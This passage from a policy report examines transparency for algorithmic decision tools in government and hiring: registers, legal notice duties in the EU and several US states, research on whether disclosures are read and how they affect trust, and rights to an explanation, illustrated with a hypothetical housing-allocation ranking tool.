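American agencies had completed an average of 54.9% of the fields in their inventory, the lowest rate in the study, while Argentina and Singapore reached 100%. But the American inventory has 21 of the 23 fields, Singapore's has eight and Argentina's has five. The average American entry therefore has about 11 or 12 completed fields (0.549 × 21), more than Singapore requests. A government could reach 100% by deleting the difficult questions. Das and Guha suggest a small compulsory core, such as the organisation, the system's status and the date of the last update, with further modules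 on matters such as risk and appeals. A survey of 34 European registers, which Peljto and colleagues cite, recommended that agencies explain missing information instead of leaving fields blank.

Das and Guha also compared national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection of government technology projects. The British register had 133 records and the European collection had 135 for the UK, but only six systems clearly appeared in both. This overlap gives an estimate of the total that is far too crude to rely on, about 3,000 systems (133 × 135 ÷ 6) by the method ecologists use to count fish. The two lists cover different kinds of project, and Das and Guha may have missed some matches. In Norway, the national list contained 48 of the 65 Norwegian systems in the European collection. Someone who wants to know what a government uses should therefore check more than one list.

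A full template can still omit what matters most to the people affected. The Canadian register has fields for a system's users, status, developer, data sources and results. Das and colleagues found that its entries rarely describe how staff use their own judgement, what training they get or how they should deal with uncertain output. For example, the entry for a tool that checks identity documents highlights its accuracy and describes its limits with the phrase "when certain criteria are met". In their reading, the entries present AI as reliable equipment rather than as part of decisions that people might contest. Another reader might judge the entries less harshly, since most of the tools are internal. But for the housing column, the most important fact is that officers work down the list in the software's order, and a register like Canada's has no obvious place for it.

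Peljto and colleagues found a similar gap in Germany. They turned Lorenz's 2025 proposal for a national register, published by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, into a checklist and applied it to two existing platforms. The platforms were weakest on training data and risk assessments. Neither was designed as a full transparency register, so the result mostly shows how much Germany would have to add to turn them into one.

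### Little help to watchdogs, some discipline for agencies

Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, interviewed 27 people who produce or might use the Dutch registers, and analysed 33 policy documents. Public bodies disclosed information selectively, and neither oversight authorities nor watchdog groups found the registers useful. But registration could discipline the agencies. According to Peljto and colleagues' summary of the finding, officials had to think about whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks in order to complete an entry. Nieuwenhuizen concludes that the registers are not yet a meaningful tool for transparency but are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise".

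In the housing office, for example, an official who has to state why the city introduced the column would discover that nobody at the city decided to introduce it. Interviews can't show how often such a discovery leads an agency to repair or drop a tool, and officials have some reason to describe their own paperwork as worthwhile. If watchdogs give up on registers because they contain so little, agencies may stop taking the registers' questions seriously.

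The watchdogs' complaints are specific. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied one entry in a Dutch city's register with four city employees, two members of a municipal ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations. The entry described Avola, software that applies the written rules on welfare benefits and recommends a result to a caseworker. The entry recorded that the city had assessed the system's effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but did not include the findings of either assessment.

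The civil society participants couldn't tell who had taken part in the assessments, when, or whether the results still applied to the current version of the software. They asked what the software's incident reports contained and how the city handled complaints in practice. The researchers obtained the rights assessment from the city and found that it gave no error rate. It stated that errors did happen but were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". An outsider who obtained the document through a freedom-of-information request would still have had no evidence of how often Avola was wrong.

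The ombudsman's staff had different concerns. One said that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power", and that an ombudsman cares more about how a system affects a person than about how it works. They also wondered whether citizens could tell which of their data the software used. The study included only two people from each kind of outside body, so it can't establish what ombudsmen or campaigners want in general, but it shows that two expert groups can find different things missing from the same entry.

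### The housing tool's entry, written twice

A resident who finds the housing office's entry wants to know what the software does with her application and what she can do about it. A version for her could read:

> Since March 2026, a computer program has read the written answers and doctors' letters in housing applications. It summarises each application in two lines and gives it a number from 0 to 100. Our officers open the applications with the highest numbers first and usually run out of flats before they reach the end of the list. The program can make mistakes. We have not yet measured how many, and will publish our first results in spring 2027. You can ask the allocations team in writing, or staff at the housing office counter, to show you your summary and number and to correct the summary if it is wrong.

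The draft is about 120 words and leaves out the term "AI" because people may think of a chatbot. The office can publish the last two sentences only if it is prepared to show people their summaries, and it has a problem if it isn't.

An ombudsman investigating complaints about the waiting list needs the resident's version too, because it records what the office has told people. But the ombudsman also has to find out whether a mistake in one family's case is part of a pattern, and who can fix it. The second version therefore has fields that would be useless to most residents.

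| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision affected | Order in which officers open files, for about forty flats a month |
| Who decided to use it | Nobody; the column arrived in an update in March 2026 and the office noticed it in September |
| Legal basis | City allocation rules, which do not mention a score; under legal review |
| Officers' discretion | Officers may open files in any order; the office does not record how often they do |
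| Data | Free-text answers and doctors' letters, which leave the city's systems |
| Supply chain | The case-management supplier writes the instructions; another company runs the language model, version unknown |
| Error rates | None yet; officers will re-read 200 files in January 2027 and report second-language applicants separately |
| Assessments | No data protection assessment before first use; one is under way, and the city will publish its findings with the date and software version |
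| Complaints since March 2026 | 31 about waiting-list position; 4 led to a change; nobody checked the software's summary in the other 27 |
| Withheld | The supplier's instructions to the model, to prevent gaming; the ombudsman may read them |

The complaints field would probably be the most useful to the ombudsman, because it shows that the office answered 27 people without looking at the summary. The British template covers how people can appeal but has no separate field for the number of appeals or their results. A resident has little use for the supply chain, but the ombudsman needs to know which company holds the right documents in order to demand them. An auditor would want more, such as the test files behind the error rates.

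The office should keep the two versions separate. In a single entry, a resident would have to read through the supply chain details to find out how to correct her summary, and if the office shortened the entry for her, the ombudsman would lose the complaint figures. The British tiers address this problem if officials write the first tier for people with a stake in the decision, rather than as a shortened version of the second.

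### Secrecy for security and against gaming

The British exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act. Officials publish whatever they would release if somebody requested a complete record under the Act. They remove any detail they would withhold, or describe it more broadly. They publish nothing only if they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, which the policy says should be rare. Suppliers' trade secrets can justify withholding technical details, but the policy warns officials against stretching this exemption. It says companies that sell tools for decisions about people should be comfortable with the standard's level of openness.

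The policy provides sample wording for a withheld field. The shorter example reads "EXEMPT: National security". In the longer one, officials explain that they weighed the public interest and concluded that details of the datasets could help people evade a defence tool. An agency that takes the exemption seriously should use the longer form, because readers can challenge a stated reason more easily than a bare label.

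The risk of gaming is a good reason to withhold certain details. Where that risk exists, as in fraud detection, the British guide advises officials to be vague about a tool's design and data but to publish how it fits into the decision. For the housing column, officials would publish that officers follow the software's order and that the software reads doctors' letters, but withhold the exact instructions to the model. If applicants knew that a letter counts, more of them might send one, which would mostly give the office better information.

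Security is a weaker argument for leaving out ordinary facts. The British guide calls obscurity a weak defence and says that if publishing such general information would endanger a tool, the tool very likely has flaws that need fixing anyway. This argument is sound for a tool's purpose and owner, but less convincing for a diagram of the system's components, which could save an attacker some work. The guide also tells officials to leave out technical specifics that create an unnecessary risk.

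There is hardly ever a good reason to hide that a tool exists, and several enforcement bodies have disclosed theirs. The Dutch regulator names Customs and the city of Amsterdam as leaders in registration. Canada's register includes a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods, and shows that the tool draws on 28 banks of personal data. The British repository lists the tool that helps inspectors choose which vehicle-testing garages to visit. These entries surely leave things out, but they give a journalist or a lawyer somewhere to start.

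British police forces don't have to report. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's reply to an information request, listed only two policing records. The department said police don't have to report because they are operationally independent of the government, a reason unrelated to secrecy. A force could publish a record with the sensitive fields blanked out, as a department would.

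The agency that wants to keep something secret also decides whether the exemption applies. In Britain, a central team checks that records are complete and easy to understand, but it does not vouch for the tools. A reader who doubts an exemption can make a freedom-of-information request and appeal if the agency refuses it, but only for a tool she already knows about. To cover tools the public doesn't know about, each agency could publish the number of records it has withheld entirely, which would rarely help anyone cheat, and an independent regulator could read the withheld records.

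### Updates and the EU database

An entry can go out of date as soon as a supplier changes the model. The British guide recommends that teams review their records every few months. When an agency stops using a tool, it has to mark the record as retired, and the government archives earlier versions. For the housing tool, a review every few months would be too infrequent, because a new model could reorder the list overnight. The office would do better to update the entry whenever the supplier gives notice of a change or the office's monthly test files produce unexpected scores.

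Old versions of an entry matter because people usually ask about past decisions. If the office turned the applicant down in November and the supplier replaced the model in December, the current entry describes software that never ranked her. Under Lorenz's proposal for Germany, the register would date and keep every version of an entry, so a reader could look up what applied on a given day. The office would also have to record which version of the software it used and when, which the civil society participants in the Dutch study could not find out about Avola.

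Governments also disagree about when an entry should first appear. Britain requires a record once a tool is in a pilot or in use. Lorenz would also leave out systems still in planning, because a list full of projects that may never start is less relevant to the public. Campaigners for earlier registration answer that people can influence a system only before the agency has bought it. A city could meet both concerns by listing planned systems separately and forbidding staff to use a tool for decisions about people until its entry is public. This ban would have applied to the housing column from the day it arrived, but the office could not have followed it until staff noticed the column.

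The EU's AI Act will create a public database of high-risk systems. The main entries will come from suppliers, who must register a system before they sell it. A public authority that uses such a system for one of the Act's listed purposes must also register that use and include summaries of its fundamental rights and data protection assessments. It may not use a system that the supplier should have registered but has not. The summaries would give readers some of the information missing from the Avola entry, where the city reported only that it had done the assessments.

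The database will not replace national registers. As the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes, some algorithms that award or recover benefits contain no AI, so the database will not cover them. Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic, so an Australian version of the database would not have included it. Entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control will go into a non-public section. Officials at the Commission and national authorities will have access to it, so someone outside the agency using a system can still check its entry.

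Registration is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so for the listed uses it should start on 2 December 2027 with the other duties. Because older systems in the public sector have until 2 August 2030 to comply, the housing software might not appear in the database until then. At forty flats a month, the city would by then have allocated more than 2,000 homes since the column first appeared.

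## Giving notice to affected people and workers

Few people will check a register before they apply for a flat, but a notice on the application form can reach them before the software processes their application. The notice won't let them choose another system, so its value depends on what else they can do once they know.

### What a notice is good for when nobody can leave

With an early warning, the housing applicant could ask what the software has recorded about her family and correct the line about the asthma, or ask an officer to read her file. She could also save the notice, so that a lawyer or a tenants' association could later show which system the office was using that month.

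Some people need an assessment to be adapted for them, so they need notice before it takes place. A job applicant with a stammer may do badly if software scores her recorded answers, because she pauses more than other candidates. She can ask for a written interview if she knows about the software beforehand, but she can only complain if she first learns of it from the rejection letter.

| What the person wants to do | What the notice has to contain | Latest useful moment |
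|---|---|---|
| Correct a mistake | The information the system uses, and how to see and change it | Before staff act on the output |
| Ask for an accommodation | The task and what the system measures | Before the test or interview |
| Ask for a person to decide | Whether that is possible, and what happens to those who ask | Before the system ranks anyone |
| Keep evidence | The system's name, its supplier and the date, in a form people can save | When they apply |
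| Complain or bring in a representative | A contact at the office and an outside body | Any time before the deadline for complaints |

Most legal duties require much less than this, often only a statement that a system is in use. An applicant would have to write in to learn anything more, and a family about to lose its home may not have time for that.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires suppliers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. AKOS's *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* explains this duty to Slovenian companies, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) cover the whole article. Unlike the city's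 chatbot, the ranking software does not interact directly with the applicant, so Article 50 does not require anyone to tell her about it.

Article 26 fits her case much better. A deployer that uses a high-risk system to make or support decisions about people must tell them it is doing so, and under the Act's preamble the notice should include the system's purpose and the type of decision. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. But these duties are among those postponed to December 2027, with an exemption for systems already on the market. The law firm Cooley points out that this exemption applies to a system's type and model, not to each copy sold. If a supplier has sold one copy of its hiring software before the deadline, it can keep selling the same design afterwards without new obligations. An employer that buys an unchanged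 product in 2029 may therefore owe its applicants no notice under Article 26.

Since 2018, EU data protection law has required organisations that collect personal data to tell people what it will be used for and who will receive it. The housing office should have revised its privacy notice in March 2026, when doctors' letters began going to a language-model company, although the law lets it name a category of recipients, such as "IT service providers", rather than the company itself. If a decision rests *solely* on automated processing and has serious effects, the organisation must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved.

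The office would reply that its officers decide. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The applicant's case is arguably stronger, because no officer opened her file and the number alone determined her place in the queue.

In Colorado, from 1 January 2027, a deployer must give clear and conspicuous notice before a system materially influences an important decision, with instructions for getting more information. A prominent public notice near the place where people apply is enough, so a sign at the housing counter or a link beside the form would qualify. The notice must be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities or limited English, but it does not have to describe what the system does.

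The October draft of the attorney general's rules would make it hard to decide who needs a notice. According to Crenshaw, the draft presumes that an output influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. A deployer can rebut the presumption, for example by showing an independent review. But the notice is due before the decision, when nobody knows whether the outcome will match the output, so careful deployers will probably notify everyone.

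California's rules, which start on the same day, require a much fuller notice but cover far fewer organisations. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business must give this notice when it collects the information, or earlier. The notice must include the kinds of personal information that affect the output, how the business uses the output, the human's role, and the alternative process for people who opt out. It must also state that the business may not retaliate against anyone who uses these rights. The rules bind only businesses, so a city would not have to send the housing applicant this notice, even though it is the one that would help the applicant most.

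Illinois has required employers to notify applicants and employees about AI in employment decisions since 1 January 2026, but has not settled what the notice must contain. According to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026), the draft rules covered any AI that "influences or facilitates" such a decision. They listed six elements:

- the developer, product and vendor
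- the decision it influences
- its purpose and the data it collects
- the kinds of job concerned
- a contact
- the right to ask for a reasonable accommodation

The state withdrew the draft in June 2026, and employers still have to comply with the statute.

Under Connecticut's law, employers using these tools must notify applicants and employees from 1 October 2027, according to Djuric (2026) in *Connecticut*. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* reads the notice duties as covering only tools deployed on or after that day. Under that reading, an employer could avoid the duties by deploying its tools before then.

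| Rule | What triggers notice | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Collecting personal data | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Direct interaction with AI | In force since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | High-risk system used at work or in decisions about people | From December 2027; August 2030 for older systems in the public sector |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Software that dominates a hiring or promotion decision | In force since July 2023 |
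| Illinois | AI used in employment decisions | In force since January 2026, without detailed rules |
| Ontario | AI used to screen, assess or select applicants for an advertised job | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado | System that materially influences an important decision | From January 2027; a court order delays enforcement |
| California | System that replaces human decision-making | From January 2027 |
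| Connecticut | Automated tools in employment decisions | From October 2027 |

Ontario requires employers to put the disclosure in the job advert. Fixing the place of the notice lets a researcher or inspector check thousands of employers quickly. In New York, employers may send the notice by email or post, so Cornell's students had no way to count all the notices. The Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, found that the share of Ontario postings with AI-related terms rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026, with an immediate jump after the rule took effect. Some of those postings are for jobs that involve AI, and the share doesn't measure how many employers screen with AI without disclosing it.

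### Whether people see the notice

*Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 40 people on a research campus read news articles, some with a statement that AI had helped to write them. Six of the 40 said afterwards that they had not noticed or read the statement in at least one session. With so few participants, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 29%. Most housing applicants would probably miss more, because the participants knew a lot about AI and were in a laboratory.

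*Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) then left those six people out of the analysis, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn how a disclosure affects its readers. But a lawmaker also needs to know about the people who missed it. If a third of applicants never see a notice and it changes the behaviour of 10% of those who read it, the notice changes the behaviour of fewer than 7% of applicants.

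Longer notices are worse at informing people. In an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 students signed up for a fictitious social network. Three quarters skipped the privacy policy altogether, and 98% raised no concern about terms that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

### Effects on trust

In 13 experiments, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) found that people trusted someone less, such as a professor marking essays, when that person disclosed using AI. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026), which reviews this research, reports their explanation that disclosure makes the work seem less legitimate. Studies of news found similar penalties, while results in advertising were mixed. The samples came from the United States, the Netherlands and Britain.

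Some disclosures do not reduce trust. In the news experiment *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a detailed account of how journalists had used AI lowered readers' trust, but a one-line disclosure did not. Yet in interviews, readers preferred the detailed version, or a short one they could expand. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts rated research summaries as better and more trustworthy when they knew a language model had been involved. Without a label, they focused on looking for robotic phrases. These readers were experts in the technology, and many believed in disclosure on principle.

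Trust is a poor measure of a good notice. The housing office has never measured how often its column is wrong, so it is sensible for an applicant to trust it less after reading the notice. A vague notice that leaves her trust unchanged has failed to inform her. Since she can't go elsewhere, the notice should be judged by whether her doubt leads her to check the summary.

### Effects on whether and how people apply

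The clearest evidence on behaviour comes from *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. The researchers randomly assigned 4,562 jobseekers to different descriptions of how a service would match them with employers. Participation was about a quarter lower among people told that AI did the matching than among those told that humans did it. A third group was told nothing about the method and took part as often as those told that humans did the matching.

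Surveys suggest a bigger drop. About two thirds of Americans told Pew in 2023 that they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI in hiring decisions. But people who need work evidently apply to employers they would rather avoid, and participation in a matching service may not reflect applications for a particular job.

Applicants can also accept AI readily once they meet it. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 real applicants for customer-service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. Given the choice, 78% took the AI. Recruiters, who had forecast the opposite, made 12% more job offers after AI interviews, and applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally. Humans still judged every interview and made the hiring decision, and the applicants had already entered the process, whereas the Stanford participants were deciding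 whether to enter. Rau and Rilke (2026) argue in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* that language models may affect hiring most by changing who applies.

Notice can also change what people write. *AI Assessment Changes Human Behavior* (2025), by Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse, reports twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who believed AI would assess them stressed their analytical qualities and played down intuition and emotion, because they assumed AI values analysis. A housing applicant who assumed the same might cut the sentence about sitting up at night with a child who can't breathe and leave the dates of his hospital visits. That could help or hurt her, depending on the supplier's instructions. The office could reduce this effect of an honest notice by stating what its allocation rules count as urgent.

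Reassurance is less useful. Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler put nearly 250 people through an online job application, accepted or rejected them, and varied how they explained the decision. According to the University of Kansas release *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*, applicants did not believe claims that the AI was unbiased, and the claims could cause resentment. The release advises hiring managers to say less, but they could equally well stop calling the AI unbiased and publish its error rate.

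Applicants seem to want a notice to give them a way to act. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American jobseekers pairs of invented hiring systems with randomly varied features, and asked each person eight times which system they would rather face. The figures below show how much each feature raised the chance that people picked a system.

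| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human is involved in the decision | 27.2 |
| A human re-reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Wang and colleagues found that respondents valued an appeal about as much when the system's error rate was 30% as when it was 10%. The researchers had expected its value to rise with the error rate if people value an appeal because it corrects mistakes. The result is consistent with people valuing a say for its own sake, but respondents may also have considered each feature separately. They made these choices on a screen, with no job at stake.

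If the result is right, judging notices by how much applicants like them could mislead, because an offer of human review will please people even if the review never changes an outcome.

### Too many notices, and the cost of honesty

An employer that discloses its software may lose a quarter of its applicants to a rival that uses the same software and does not disclose it. The Stanford result helps explain why few employers disclose voluntarily. If someone checks compliance, a duty that covers every employer removes much of this disadvantage, because applicants can no longer turn to a rival that uses the software without saying so. Where enforcement is as weak as New York's has been, employers that comply remain at a disadvantage to those that don't. Schilke and Reimann found that people who used AI lost more of others' trust when a third party exposed it than when they disclosed it themselves,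 but this gives employers a reason to disclose only if exposure is likely.

A public office does not lose applicants to a rival, because nobody can apply for the city's flats elsewhere. But if 3,000 families were eligible to apply and the notice put off 2% of them, that would be 60 families, more than the number of flats the office lets in a month. The office would see only a slight fall in demand. It should watch for such a fall after it introduces the notice, particularly among people who write in a second language.

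The other danger is repetition. The city may use AI to filter spam, translate letters, answer questions and rank applicants. If each use came with a similar banner, the notice about ranking, which affects who gets a home, would look like the rest. The National Law Review's *Rocky Mountain Rewrite* (2026) explains that Colorado's legislature removed the 2024 law's general "AI use" notices and kept those tied to important decisions. That seems the right distinction, and the city can list its other tools in the register.

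Colorado made one exception, which lets health-care providers give patients a "general notice of use of advanced technologies" among their other paperwork. Patients may come to ignore such a notice, since they could read it at every clinic without learning anything about their own care.

### Workers and their representatives

A call-centre worker who learns that software scores her calls can do little more about it on her own than the housing applicant can. But the same software scores her colleagues, and they may have a union or elected council that can compare many members' scores and refuse something the employer wants.

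What workers' representatives can do with a notice depends on which right comes with it. *Information* means that the employer gives representatives the facts early enough to study. *Consultation* adds an exchange of views before the employer decides. A 2002 EU directive requires both for decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. Each country chooses whether the directive applies to companies with at least 50 staff or workplaces with at least 20. Under *co-determination*, the employer can't go ahead without the representatives' agreement or a ruling from a conciliation board. German works councils, which employees elect, have this power over technical systems that can monitor behaviour or performance. Since 2021, they have also been able to call in an outside expert on AI at the employer's expense.

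Even this power has limits. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT. The staff used it through their own accounts, so the employer had no means of monitoring what they did there.

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through an app, such as food delivery. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A platform must tell its workers and their representatives about automated systems that monitor or make decisions about workers. This includes the categories of data, the main parameters and their relative importance, and the grounds on which the system can suspend an account or refuse payment. Workers must get this information by their first working day and before any change that affects their working conditions. Representatives get a fuller version and may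 choose an expert to help them, whom the platform pays if it has more than 250 workers in the country.

A directive binds governments, so in a country that missed the deadline, a courier normally can't rely on it against a private platform until parliament passes a law. Spain and Italy had similar rules before the directive. Since 2021, Spanish works councils in every industry have had a right to know the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions. Italy gave workers and unions a similar right in 2022 but narrowed it a year later to fully automated systems. A tool like the housing column wouldn't count as fully automated whenever an officer opened the file.

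Unions have used information about algorithms in court and in bargaining. In Bologna, three unions challenged the way Deliveroo ranked its riders. Riders with a high ranking could book the best shifts first, and a rider who missed a booked shift without cancelling in time lost ranking. An individual rider would have noticed only that the good shifts were gone, but the unions could show that the rule made no exception for illness or strikes. In December 2020 the court found the system discriminatory and awarded the unions €50,000. In 2023 a court in Palermo ruled against another delivery company, Foodinho, for not informing unions about its automated systems. In Spain, the two largest unions negotiated an agreement with Just Eat in 2021 that gives workers' representatives information about its algorithms and a joint committee to discuss them.

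These are cases that unions won in an industry with well-organised campaigns, and they leave out the councils that received a technical document and did not act on it. Still, they show representatives finding an unfair rule that no single worker could see and getting an employer to negotiate about it, which rarely happens through individual notices.

American workers have fewer existing protections to rely on. About one in ten belongs to a union, although employers must give a recognised union information relevant to bargaining if the union asks. The withdrawn Illinois draft would have required employers to send the notice to unions automatically, which matters because a union can't ask about software it has never heard of. Employers would also have had to give notice through several channels at once, including handbooks, posters, websites and job adverts.

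A log of every change housing officers make to the software's ordering of applicants would help an applicant who complains, but it would also let a manager rank officers by how often they disagree with the software. Officers who fear being ranked this way will stop disagreeing. Before the office switches on the log, it should tell the officers and their union who can read it, and agree with them in writing that managers won't use it to judge individuals.

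### The housing notice, rewritten

Suppose the city's lawyers add this sentence to the foot of the application form:

> We may use advanced technologies, including artificial intelligence, to improve the efficiency of our services. For more information, see our Privacy Policy.

The word "may" leaves the applicant unsure whether anything happens to her own file, and "efficiency" describes a benefit to the office. The sentence comes after the box where she has already written her answers. It would probably fall short of Colorado's standard as well, since it doesn't mention a decision about her. The office could put this above the box instead:

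> A computer program will read what you write here and any doctor's letter you upload. It will write a two-line summary and give your application a number from 0 to 100. Our officers open the applications with the highest numbers first and usually run out of flats before they reach the end of the list. The program can make mistakes. On the next page you can check its summary and correct it. You can tick this box if you want an officer to read your application without the program, and you will not lose your place. You can get help by phoning the allocations team or asking the tenants' association.

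After she presses "send", the next page shows her the result:

> The program wrote: "Applicant has asthma. Needs a two-bedroom flat." Is anything wrong or missing?

The woman in the example could put her son back in without knowing anything about language models or requesting her file in writing. The page reveals nothing about the supplier's instructions, so it adds little to the risk that people will game the system.

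The wording commits the office to additional work. The model produces the summary and the number together, so correcting only the text would leave the old number in place. The software has to score the corrected application again, or an officer has to set its position. To keep the promise that nobody loses a place, the office also needs a rule for where applications without a number go in a list sorted by number.

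If reading a file by hand takes ten minutes and 5% of 3,000 applicants tick the box, the officers need 25 hours. If half of them tick it, the officers need 250 hours, and the office would have to ask whether the column is worth keeping. An office that can't spare the 25 hours should delete the offer rather than print it and ignore the ticks.

Thousands of people already on the list applied before this notice existed. They need a letter or text message with a link to their own summary, and so does everyone on the list if a new model changes the scores. People who apply at the counter should get the notice on paper. The office should translate the notice into the languages its applicants use most, since the software is most likely to misread letters from people who need a translation.

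The notice is about a hundred words long, and some applicants will skip it. Its first sentence therefore has to convey the main point on its own, and checking the summary has to be a required step in the form. Further details, such as the supplier's name or the legal basis, can go behind a link for the few who want them.

The office can test whether these measures work. It could stop twenty applicants after they finish the form and ask who will read their letter first, and what they would do if something in it came out wrong. Then it could show the summary automatically to half of the next 400 applicants, chosen at random, and give the other half a link to it. If 30 people in the first group correct a mistake and 4 in the second do, about 26 people who got the link missed a mistake they would have corrected if they had been shown the summary.

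## Explaining decisions and letting people challenge them

An *explanation* is an account, given after a decision, of how the system's output contributed to it. The housing applicant reads the notice on the form before anything has gone wrong, but by the time she receives an explanation, she has been refused and knows what she has lost. The explanation is also shorter than a notice about the whole system, because it covers only the decision about her own family.

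The Dutch data protection authority documented a similar case, according to the trade publication PPC Land. A man named Jason had waited a long time for social housing without being invited to a viewing. He asked for his personal data and discovered that software had excluded him at the first stage of selection because it had miscalculated his income. A general notice that software sorted the applicants would not have revealed this error.

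### What people can ask for

In the EU, people can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them and have mistakes corrected. When a decision is solely automated and has serious effects, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives them the right to an account of the logic used and, normally, to have a human step in and hear their objections. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has made it harder for organisations to avoid these duties by arguing that a human made the decision.

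The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU treated the scoring itself as the decision because otherwise the woman could not get an explanation from anyone. The agency would say it had decided nothing, and the lender generally would not have the information. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that the German court still had to establish whether the score had determined her refusal.

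The housing applicant could use the same reasoning against the city. But SCHUFA calculates scores on its own account, whereas the housing supplier probably processes files on the city's behalf. The city would therefore have to give the explanation.

The judgment raises a worse problem for the city, because decisions of this kind are forbidden unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The office let flats for years without a score, the city's allocation rules don't mention one, and nobody asked applicants for consent. If the decision uses health data, such as the doctor's letter, the only exceptions are explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An applicant who asks how the software ranked her may therefore find grounds to argue that the office should not have ranked her this way at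 all.

In a 2025 case about an Austrian woman, the CJEU set out what a good explanation of an automated decision contains. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. One suitable way may be to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. An organisation that claims a trade secret must show the material to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

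Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on the system's output, even if a human made them, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Its start date is debatable because Article 86 isn't in the chapter that the Digital Omnibus postponed, but that chapter determines which systems are high-risk. The exemption for older public-sector software probably delays the right until 2030 for the housing office.

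Since the 1970s, US federal credit law has required lenders that refuse an application to send an *adverse-action notice* with the specific main reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the rule advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also lets the lender name a factor without explaining how it counted, so "length of residence" is sufficient.

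Colorado extends the approach to housing, jobs and public benefits from January 2027. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision that a system materially influenced, the deployer must describe the decision and the system's role in it, and explain how to request more information, correct factual errors and ask for human review. The statute does not expressly require the deployer to give reasons, but the attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 would (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, 2026). The deployer would have to disclose any score that was one of the main reasons. The draft gives the example of a tenant charged a double deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100.

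The October revision still lets people obtain their final score on request. Crenshaw objected that applicants could use scores to work out how a model operates, and asked the state to require disclosure of only the categories of data behind the scores. A single score reveals very little about a model, though thousands of scores with the matching files might reveal a lot.

| Law | What triggers the right | Explanation | Correction | Human review |
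|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A solely automated decision with serious effects | Which data the organisation used, and how | Any inaccurate personal data | Yes, in most permitted cases |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A harmful decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the decision's main elements | None | None |
| US credit law | Refusal of credit | Main reasons | Errors in credit reports | None |
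| Colorado | An unfavourable outcome that a system materially influenced | The system's role; main reasons under the draft rules | Facts, but not scores or predictions | Where commercially reasonable |
| California | A business replaces human decision-making with a system | Purpose, parameters, output and how the business used it | General privacy right only | An appeal, unless the business offers an opt-out |

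### One refusal explained in three ways

Suppose that the applicant's number in November was 43 and that the last of the forty flats went to an application with 71. The office could explain the refusal by giving its main reasons:

> We could not offer you a flat in November. A computer program gave your application a score of 43 out of 100. Our officers opened the applications with the highest scores first, and the last flat went to an application that scored 71, so no officer read yours. You scored 43 mainly because the program recorded asthma in an adult, recorded no illness in a child, and found no date by which you must leave your home.

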